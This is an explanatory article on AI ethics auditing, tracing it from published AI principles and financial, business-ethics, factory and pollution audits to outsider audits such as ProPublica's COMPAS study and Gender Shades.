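# AI ethics auditing: its origins, its practitioners and the gap between principles and audit procedures

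## What an AI ethics audit is

An AI ethics audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against ethical criteria such as fairness, privacy and accountability. The auditor reports whether the evidence shows that the system or organisation met the criteria. Companies audit their own products or hire outside firms to do so, and journalists and academics sometimes audit a product without the company's consent. Computer scientists have studied how to check software for reliability since the 1970s, but proposals to audit algorithms on ethical grounds date only from about 2014, according to *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021).

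A typical audit might examine whether a hiring tool treats women and men alike. The auditor needs a definition of "alike" and records of who applied and what the tool did with their applications, and then compares the results for women and men. Who makes this judgment also matters, because the people closest to the evidence have a stake in the answer. The vendor wants to sell the tool, and a rejected applicant knows only her own result.

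The evidence can also be hard to obtain. In the United States, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software scores, sorts and ranks job applicants for employers. Mobley alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. The claims first covered race, age and disability discrimination, and the plaintiffs added sex discrimination in 2026. They had not proven any of these claims by November of that year, according to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. The court has declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and Workday is not free to open their accounts. Much of the evidence on how applicants fared is therefore held separately by the employers who bought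 the software.

### The wave of AI principles

Organisations first responded to such worries by publishing "AI principles", documents that state how people should and should not use AI. They began around 2016, as reports of harmful AI outcomes became more frequent. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents and dated 88% of them to after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the rest came from universities, professional societies, non-profits and international bodies. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. No African or South American country appeared as an issuer in its own right. Organisations continued to publish principles after that count, and Nandi (2025), in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*, cites a 2023 study that analysed 200 sets of guidelines and policies.

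Jobin and her co-authors sorted the contents of the 84 documents under eleven values.

| Value | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

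Five values appear in more than half of the documents, though none appears in all of them. These counts show only which values the documents mention, and when Jobin and colleagues read the passages, they found much less agreement about what the values meant. Under "transparency", some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the limitations of a system, and others their investments in AI. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that assigned it named developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". It was also unclear who should enforce the principles. Calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions.

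### Why principles gave no one a way to check conduct

The values favoured in AI ethics resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, which medicine has made work reasonably well. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance is misleading, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and a duty to put the client's interests first, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Developers who ignore an employer's fairness principle, for example, usually face no equivalent of the bodies that can revoke a doctor's licence for breaching medical ethics.

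The wording of AI principles is also a difficulty. Mökander and colleagues observe that people tend to read the principles either so strictly that the resulting systems become mechanical or so loosely that they provide no guidance. The looseness allows "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from various sources to justify what it already does, and "bluewashing", in which it makes unsupported claims to look more ethical than it is.

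People can honestly interpret the same principle differently. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) gives the case of a technology company and an outside auditor who do so. Fairness in hiring is another example. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A screening tool advances 45 of the qualified men, 27 of the qualified women, and nobody else. Because it advanced 90% of the qualified applicants of each sex, a company can call it fair under the definition known as equality of opportunity. But it advanced 45% of all the men and only 27% of all the women, so an auditor can call it unfair under the definition known as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

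Mökander and colleagues list these among definitions of fairness that exclude one another. That is slightly too strong here, because the tool could satisfy both by also advancing 18 women who lack the qualifications. Few employers would accept that, though, and the word "fairness" in a principle does not settle whether they should.

An auditor needs a criterion, a statement specific enough for evidence to show whether it is met. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires criteria to be verifiable or observable conditions on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion, using evidence obtainable during the audit. "The tool advanced women at no less than 80% of the rate for men last year" meets this requirement, while "The tool shall be fair" does not. On the numbers above, the auditor would report that the tool did not meet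 the 80% criterion. The auditor can reach that finding without a theory of justice, though defending the choice of criterion requires one.

Auditors can still use published principles. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues (2020) acknowledged the complaint that AI principles are vague and offer little accountability. They still proposed that a company's internal auditors assess a system against the company's declared principles before its release, because there were no formal, universal standards to use instead.

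### Definitions

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the people and firms in the field, provides a definition that later researchers often use. In an AI audit or algorithmic audit, an auditor judges an AI system against stated criteria, then reports the results and suggests improvements. The report may go to the auditee (the organisation whose system or conduct the auditor examines), to the public, or to another party such as a regulator or a court. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez adopt the same definition for what they call AI ethics audits in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*.

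This definition is broad. It requires neither independence nor publication, so a company's confidential review of its own model can qualify. Lam and colleagues, who worked at the auditing company BABL AI, set stricter requirements for what they call a criterion audit. It must have an independent outside auditor, public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and at least partial disclosure of the results. They also want the auditor to have formal access to the system, which would exclude much of the work of journalists and academics. The stricter definition makes the word "audit" more precise, but it leaves out some of the investigations that first made algorithmic discrimination widely known.

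Ethics-based auditing is a narrower term. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) use it for a structured process of checking whether a person, department or piece of software behaves consistently with relevant principles or norms. They limit it to what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. They say "ethics-based" instead of "ethical" because the word describes the standard used and makes no claim about the auditor's virtue. That standard can be any coherent and justifiable set of principles, including the auditee's own. A company can therefore do well by keeping to undemanding principles, and Mökander and colleagues concede that the procedure is not morally good in itself.

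"AI ethics audit" is the wider term because it also covers audits against laws on ethical matters such as discrimination. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, sorts audits by whether their baseline is technical, legal or ethical, but adds that these categories overlap in practice. For instance, to show that a tool complies with discrimination law, an auditor will usually have to run technical tests on it.

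### Assessments, evaluations, certificates and assurance

A risk or impact assessment of a hiring tool looks for what could go wrong and for whom. It produces an open-ended list of risks in order of priority, whereas an audit, as Lam and colleagues define it, has to reach a determination such as pass or fail. In accounting, a risk assessment is one step in planning an audit. Schiff and colleagues found that many AI auditors nonetheless use "risk assessment" and "audit" interchangeably.

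A model evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often a hiring tool ranks a qualified applicant above an unqualified one. The result becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares it with a criterion. Evaluations also tend to cover only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites research in which more than 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. For a hiring tool, the full system would include the employer's settings and the recruiter who reads the scores. By contrast, the paper describes aerospace audits that have independent outside auditors, a traceable procedure under a recognised standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. Work labelled an AI audit often lacks these features.

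A certificate is an official document in which an outside body attests that a product or organisation has reached a certain status. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it does not have to lead to one, since a company can also audit itself for purely internal purposes.

Assurance is the auditor's formal opinion that a claim meets stated criteria, along with a level of confidence in that opinion. The confidence depends on how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies with the most capable AI systems. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's statements and verify more themselves, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error.

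Researchers do not use "audit" and "assurance" consistently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" for a constructive review of both processes and outcomes throughout a system's life, and "audit" for a narrower, more punitive check on outcomes, mostly after release. They acknowledge that other researchers call the broader review an audit. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "AI assurance" on a report's cover whether anyone has given a formal opinion.

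### Who audits, and what they examine

The commonest way to classify audits is by the auditor's relation to the auditee. Costanza-Chock and colleagues distinguish three positions and give examples of each:

- In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as the press reported in 2018.
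- In a second-party audit, a contractor does the work. The consultancy ORCAA, for example, audited HireVue, a company that sells software for screening job candidates.
- In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the auditee. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

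Auditors with more access tend to have less independence, meaning freedom from financial, personal and contractual pressure. Employees can inspect the code and data and are well placed to get a fault repaired, but their employers seldom publish what they find. Outsiders can publish what they like, but usually have to work from whatever they can observe or obtain. A contractor may get access, but a fee from the auditee is a problem for independence. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite precedents in other industries where auditees compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

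Many writers call any outside auditor a "third party", paid or not. Lam and colleagues, however, accept a paid auditor as independent only if rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. Without those safeguards, they count even an outside contractor's work as a form of self-assessment.

Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. An algorithmic audit covers one system's data, model and outputs. In a well-known example, Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, audited Google's advertisements. Nandi reports that the ads were 25% more likely to suggest arrest records for names that sounded Black than for names that sounded white. A governance audit covers an organisation's policies, roles and development processes. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check whether its use of AI in drug development matched its published principles. Mökander calls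 that auditor a third party, but in the terms above this was a second-party audit because AstraZeneca hired the auditor.

The two classifications are linked in practice. Sweeney needed no permission from Google to run searches and compare the ads, but reviewing a company's internal approval process requires access to the company. Employees and contractors therefore do most governance audits, while outsiders concentrate on what they can observe a system doing. If an algorithmic audit finds that a tool disadvantages women, it may not identify the cause. A governance audit can trace the decisions that led to the tool, but an organisation with orderly procedures may still release one that discriminates.

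### From principle to criterion

Every ethics audit requires someone to turn a principle into criteria an auditor can check. Parts of the principle may be lost in the process, and the audit's value depends on which parts remain. If "hiring software should be fair" becomes a comparison of selection rates for women and men, the auditor can give a definite answer. But the comparison leaves out whether the tool identifies people who would do the job well, and whether rejected applicants can learn the reason and contest it. It may even miss discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. A vendor whose tool passes can advertise the result as proof that the product is ethical, which critics call audit washing.

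## Financial, ethics and factory audits before AI

Auditors had to turn vague claims into checkable ones long before anyone audited an algorithm. British company law requires accounts that give a "true and fair view" of a business. That phrase is about as vague as a promise that hiring software is fair, but auditors can check it because accountants have agreed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as income and which debts belong on the balance sheet. Designers of AI audits often take financial auditing as their model, but their work also resembles companies' audits of their own ethics and the inspections that certify supplier factories, both of which are weaker traditions.

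### How a financial audit works

An outside financial auditor examines a company's statements to decide whether they are free of material misstatement due to fraud or error. Schiff and colleagues divide the work into planning, performing and reporting.

Suppose a furniture maker reports a pre-tax profit of $100 million. While planning, the auditor learns how the company does business and where its accounts are most likely to be wrong. If managers' bonuses depend on annual sales, they may be tempted to record January's orders in December, so the auditor plans extra checks on December. The auditor also sets a threshold for materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, here $5 million, but in 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market,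 warned that a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

The auditor then collects evidence about the company's internal controls, such as a procedure for matching every invoice to a delivery record. The auditor also checks a sample of transactions, counts stock in the warehouse and asks customers directly what they owe. Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. A clean opinion gives reasonable, but not absolute, assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement. An auditor who finds a material misstatement can issue a qualified or adverse opinion, and one who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

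Accountants and legislators spent more than a century building the institutions that financial audits depend on. Accounting rules define a correct figure for both company and auditor, and the law gives the auditor access to the books. Regulators license accountants and can withdraw their licences, and investors who lose money through a negligent audit can sue. AI auditors have had no settled equivalent of most of this. They also lack accountants' shared practice for judging materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter. Accountants can use that practice to assess a 5% error in reported profit, but AI auditors have had no comparable way to assess a 5% gap between the selection rates of men and women.

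Professional standards also require the auditor to be independent of the company, both in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact means an unbiased state of mind, and independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would see no reason to doubt it. Research on audit quality cited by Schiff and colleagues adds less formal qualities, including professional scepticism and loyalty to minority shareholders. These shareholders rely on the auditor's opinion but have little say in choosing the auditor. Job applicants are in a similar position when a vendor commissions an audit of its hiring tool.

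### Enron and the sale of consulting

Enron, an energy-trading company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had used partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, to hide debts and losses. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had given Enron clean audit opinions for years. A month before the bankruptcy, Enron cut the profits it had reported since 1997 by almost $600 million.

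In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Such an arrangement creates two conflicts of interest. An audit partner who refuses to approve the accounts may lose the firm the client's consulting work as well as the audit, which roughly doubles the revenue at risk. The firm may also end up checking its own work. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, and its external auditors then had to judge controls that their colleagues had helped to run.

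Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that Enron had declined to make $51 million of corrections the auditors proposed in 1997, and that Andersen had approved the accounts anyway because it judged the amount immaterial. Enron reported a profit of $105 million that year, but Andersen had compared the corrections with a much higher "normalised" profit that left out unusual items.

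The consulting fees may not have caused that decision, since the audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron satisfied. The bias also doesn't have to be deliberate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists and economists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

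In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another after five years. The act also created an oversight board that decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them.

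But Congress kept the basic arrangement, in which a company pays the firm that audits it. According to Duflo and her co-authors, three former SEC chairmen testified that companies should have to change auditors periodically. The act did not require this, so a company can usually keep the same firm for decades. In 2013 Duflo and her colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of paid outside auditors.

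### Business ethics audits

Companies in the 1990s also audited their ethics. An ethics auditor usually applied a code that the company had written for itself, whereas a financial auditor applies rules that bind every company. Schiff and colleagues quote Muel Kaptein, who in 1998 defined an ethics audit as a systematic description, analysis and evaluation of the relevant aspects of a corporation's ethics. They also quote Rosthorn's narrower definition from 2000, a regular, complete and documented measurement of whether the company complied with its published ethics policies.

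The difference matters when the code has gaps. Suppose a code forbids employees to accept gifts worth more than $50 but does not mention payments to foreign agents. An auditor can compare the gift register with suppliers' records and ask employees whether they would report a manager who broke the rule. Under Rosthorn's definition, the auditor could report full compliance even if the company was paying bribes through its agents. Under Kaptein's definition, the auditor could also criticise the code itself.

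Enron had a 64-page code of ethics. The board waived its rules on conflicts of interest so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that later helped bring down the company. An auditor who checked only for compliance might have recorded the waiver as a board-approved exception.

Companies used ethics audits to find weaknesses that could lead to misconduct, to learn whether employees took their responsibilities seriously, and to show that their ethics programmes were more than symbolic. Internal auditors often did the work, and companies often kept the results private because they wanted to improve employees' behaviour more than to inform the public. Employees may speak more candidly about misconduct if their answers will not be published, but a private audit does little to convince outsiders that the programme is real. Kaptein also complained that the academic literature lacked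 a cohesive theory of what these audits should do.

AI ethics audits began in much the same way, with a company's own AI principles in place of its code of conduct. Schiff and colleagues expect regulation to make them more like financial audits.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

Many clothing brands that buy from factories abroad rely on social audits, in which inspectors check a factory's working conditions against a labour standard. Social Accountability International created one such standard, SA8000, in 1997. It covers nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages, according to a news extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors certified Pakistani factory as safe before disaster*.

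Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, received an SA8000 certificate on 20 August 2012, as Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirmed. On 11 September the factory burned down, killing more than 250 people. Official reports gave 259 and later 262 deaths, while Social Accountability International wrote of nearly 300. The exact number is uncertain because the fire made many bodies unrecognisable and the factory had registered only 268 workers for social security, although police estimated that 1,293 were in the building.

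*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, gives the most detailed account. It cites a federal report that found that the factory had no fire alarms, the windows were covered with grids and two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. The owners had illegally built a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

Social Accountability International owned the SA8000 standard, and a related body accredited the firms that issued certificates. One of those firms, the Italian company RINA, certified Ali Enterprises. RINA never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. It subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, which had no SA8000 accreditation and was known for approving an unusually high share of Pakistani factories. After the fire, the two standards bodies said RINA alone was responsible for decisions at the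 factory, and RINA blamed the government for failing to follow up its own inspections.

RINA maintained that the factory had complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had then changed. But one worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came, and survivors told *The New York Times* that they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. RINA's and the workers' accounts are partly compatible, because an auditor who comes on an expected day may see a factory that meets the standard. But buyers wanted to know about ordinary working days. RINA would also have to explain the mezzanine, unless the owners built it after the audit.

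Labour groups asked to see the audit reports and a list of the factory's customers. The standards bodies refused, citing confidentiality, and RINA also refused to cooperate. Social Accountability International later stopped certifiers from subcontracting audits in Pakistan. In 2018, survivors and labour groups filed a complaint against RINA with an Italian government office that mediates under OECD guidelines. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement requiring it to pay the families and improve its audits, as Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* recounts.

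Sarbanes-Oxley gave an American regulator power over the auditors of public companies. No comparable body could compel RINA to open its files, and the workers had no right to read the report on their safety.

### Power's argument that auditors check the controls

Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, described SA8000 certification as the result of an audit of a company's "policies, procedures and documentation". A factory can have a written evacuation plan and still keep an exit locked. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had already made a general argument about such audits in *The Audit Society* (1997).

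Power was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often cannot observe the conduct that people care about, such as whether a lecturer teaches well, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling that conduct, including written procedures, records and approvals. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors want. Sometimes this paperwork has little connection to the work, which continues as before. In other cases the work changes to suit the audit, as when a lecturer spends less time with students and more on documenting course objectives. Either way, a good report can reassure the public even if it contains little information about the teaching.

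Power also argued that failures rarely discredit auditing in general, and that people instead blame the particular auditor and call for more or better audits. The response to Enron's failed audit fits this description. Sarbanes-Oxley added a requirement that the auditors of larger public companies give a separate opinion on the companies' internal controls over financial reporting.

Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges that Power's terms spread through the social sciences and into serious journalism but, as her title indicates, rejects the idea that they describe a real kind of society. Other criticism concerns how the effects Power described persist and change. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a model in which the audit trail is a "formative process", meaning that creating records for an audit helps to shape the organisation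 that creates them.

Auditors also have practical reasons to check controls. They cannot examine each of ten million transactions, and a good control works on days when no auditor is present. In Karachi, a reliable system for keeping the exits unlocked would have protected workers better than a single satisfactory inspection. Checking controls becomes a problem when the auditor never tests whether they affect conduct. Financial auditors try to avoid this by testing both the controls and a sample of the transactions.

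Measuring conduct directly does not guarantee an honest audit either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors had to measure factories' air and water pollution, and many still reported false numbers.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to take pollution readings there in three seasons each year and report them to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards that resemble common proposals for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports.

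The safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants could also shop around for lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more business.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. For plants in the new system, they made four changes:

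- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

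Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new system reduced that overstatement by about 80%, to roughly 5 points.

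The researchers could test whether the difference arose because more honest firms had volunteered for the new system, since some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random and paid from the fund than under the old system, so their incentives seem to explain the difference better than their character does.

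The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the drop at 28%. This result is less secure than the one about honest reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the improvement came from plants far above it.

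The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Accurate audits probably changed the plants' behaviour only because the regulator was ready to act on the findings. A company that receives a critical AI audit but faces no penalty has much less reason to respond.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Repeat readings alone would do little if auditors still needed a lenient reputation to be hired. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus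 took effect, which is some evidence that the bonus itself had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else may have contributed.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor plants could choose the auditor. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the project or to audit their own work. The rules leave the amount and payment of audit fees to later guidelines, so they do not guarantee the central fund used in the experiment.

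Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries. One obstacle to applying them to AI audits is that the experiment needed a second team that could repeat the auditor's measurements. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates if the employer had kept the data, but there is no instrument for measuring "dignity" or "solidarity".

### What AI auditing took from earlier audits

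AI auditors adopted the procedures of older audits more readily than the institutions that support them. Schiff and colleagues found that AI ethics audits follow the planning, performing and reporting stages of a financial audit, but seldom produce a public report or involve affected people in depth. Private groups such as ForHumanity and the engineering association IEEE have developed audit criteria and certificates for AI, much as Social Accountability International did for factories. *Outsider Oversight* compares audit systems in fields from finance to health care and finds that nearly all have specific standards that limit what the auditor must examine. It recommends that designers of AI audits also settle who selects and pays the auditors, what access they get and what happens to their findings. Auditors who work without the company's consent took a separate method from civil-rights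 field tests, in which matched applicants approach the same landlord or employer.

| Earlier practice | What AI auditing took from it | What AI auditing lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audits | The three stages, risk assessment and the language of assurance | Agreed rules, a materiality threshold, a licensed profession, guaranteed access and clear liability |
| Business ethics audits | The company's own principles as criteria, and internal review | Public reports and a shared theory, which ethics audits had also lacked |
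| Factory social audits | Private standards and certificates | Routine contact with the people affected, and a remedy for them when a certificate proves wrong |
| Gujarat's reformed pollution audits | Arguments for separating auditors from the companies they audit | Random assignment, a common fund, repeat measurements and a regulator ready to act on the results |

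## Gender Shades and audits by outsiders

In a civil-rights field test, researchers send out people who differ in race or sex but are otherwise as alike as possible. A Black tester and a white tester might visit the same rental office on the same day, state the same income and ask for the same kind of apartment. If agents at office after office show the white tester three apartments and tell the Black tester that nothing is available, race is the most plausible explanation. The method appealed to people who wanted to test software from outside the company that sold it, because researchers do not need the landlord's records or consent.

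### From rental offices to websites

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how American civic groups and researchers began studying discrimination together in the 1940s and 1950s. They had few civil-rights laws to invoke, so they relied on persuasion, and some groups met with the businesses they had tested to discuss the results. In the 1970s the US housing department paid for large in-person tests, which community groups helped run. These tests documented discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

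In-person tests are expensive, and two testers are never exactly alike. Many researchers therefore switched to written applications from invented people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with sets of four résumés, varying whether the name at the top sounded Black or white. Résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. (Vecchione and colleagues write that Black applicants were 50% less likely to get one, but the same gap works out at about a third less.)

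Written applications gave researchers more control but covered less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the callback.

In the 2010s researchers automated the method. A "sock puppet" is a program that poses as a user of a website, and researchers can create hundreds of them that differ in one respect. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues set the gender in Google's ad settings to male for half their simulated users and to female for the other half. They sent every simulated user to the same job sites and recorded the ads that followed. An ad for help finding jobs that paid more than $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The researchers could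 not tell whether Google or its advertisers had caused the difference.

An early audit by journalists used public records. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true because they use different measures of fairness.

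### How Gender Shades tested three products

The best-known audit by outsiders is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photo. Buolamwini and Gebru gave each product faces they had already labeled by sex and compared its error rates across sexes and skin types. This differs from a field test, in which researchers vary one trait and hold the rest constant.

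Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru first needed suitable photos, because the standard test sets mostly showed light-skinned people. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government test set, were darker-skinned women. A product could misjudge every one of them and still score above 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new photo set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were public and free to use, and the six parliaments had relatively high shares of women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the set.

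The researchers labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories change from country to country and people within one category can look very different. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Three annotators labelled the photos and a dermatologist decided the final labels. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so an error of one step would usually leave a person in the same group. The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white. To label sex, the annotators relied on names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance.

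The three products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that used the brand name Face++. Each company offered its software through an API, an online service that receives a photo from a customer's program and returns a label. In April and May 2017 the products gave the wrong sex for the following percentages of faces.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
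|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's product was almost 94% accurate overall, a figure that hid its errors on one in five darker-skinned women. Separate figures for sex and for skin type would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ did badly on women and on darker-skinned people as groups, but it was almost always right about darker-skinned men.

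Differences between countries' photos cannot explain the whole gap in accuracy. The photos from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have caused more errors, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament published consistent, high-resolution portraits of both lighter and darker members. On those portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes. The researchers could not establish the cause because they could not see the training data. They suggest that skin colour itself may matter less than face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data.

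### The follow-up test

In December 2017 the researchers sent the paper, with company names removed, to the three companies so that they could respond before publication. *The New York Times* reported the results, with names, in February 2018. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker women, 2017 (%) | Error on darker women, 2018 (%) | Error on all faces, 2018 (%) |
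|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM within about two months of receiving the paper and the others within about six. Their products improved most on darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the audit. Overall accuracy also rose, so the companies did not have to sacrifice it to narrow the gap.

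It is less certain that public naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. The named companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of photo, because the paper described the test set in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Buolamwini co-wrote both the audit and the study of its effects. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so it is hard to believe the audit had no influence.

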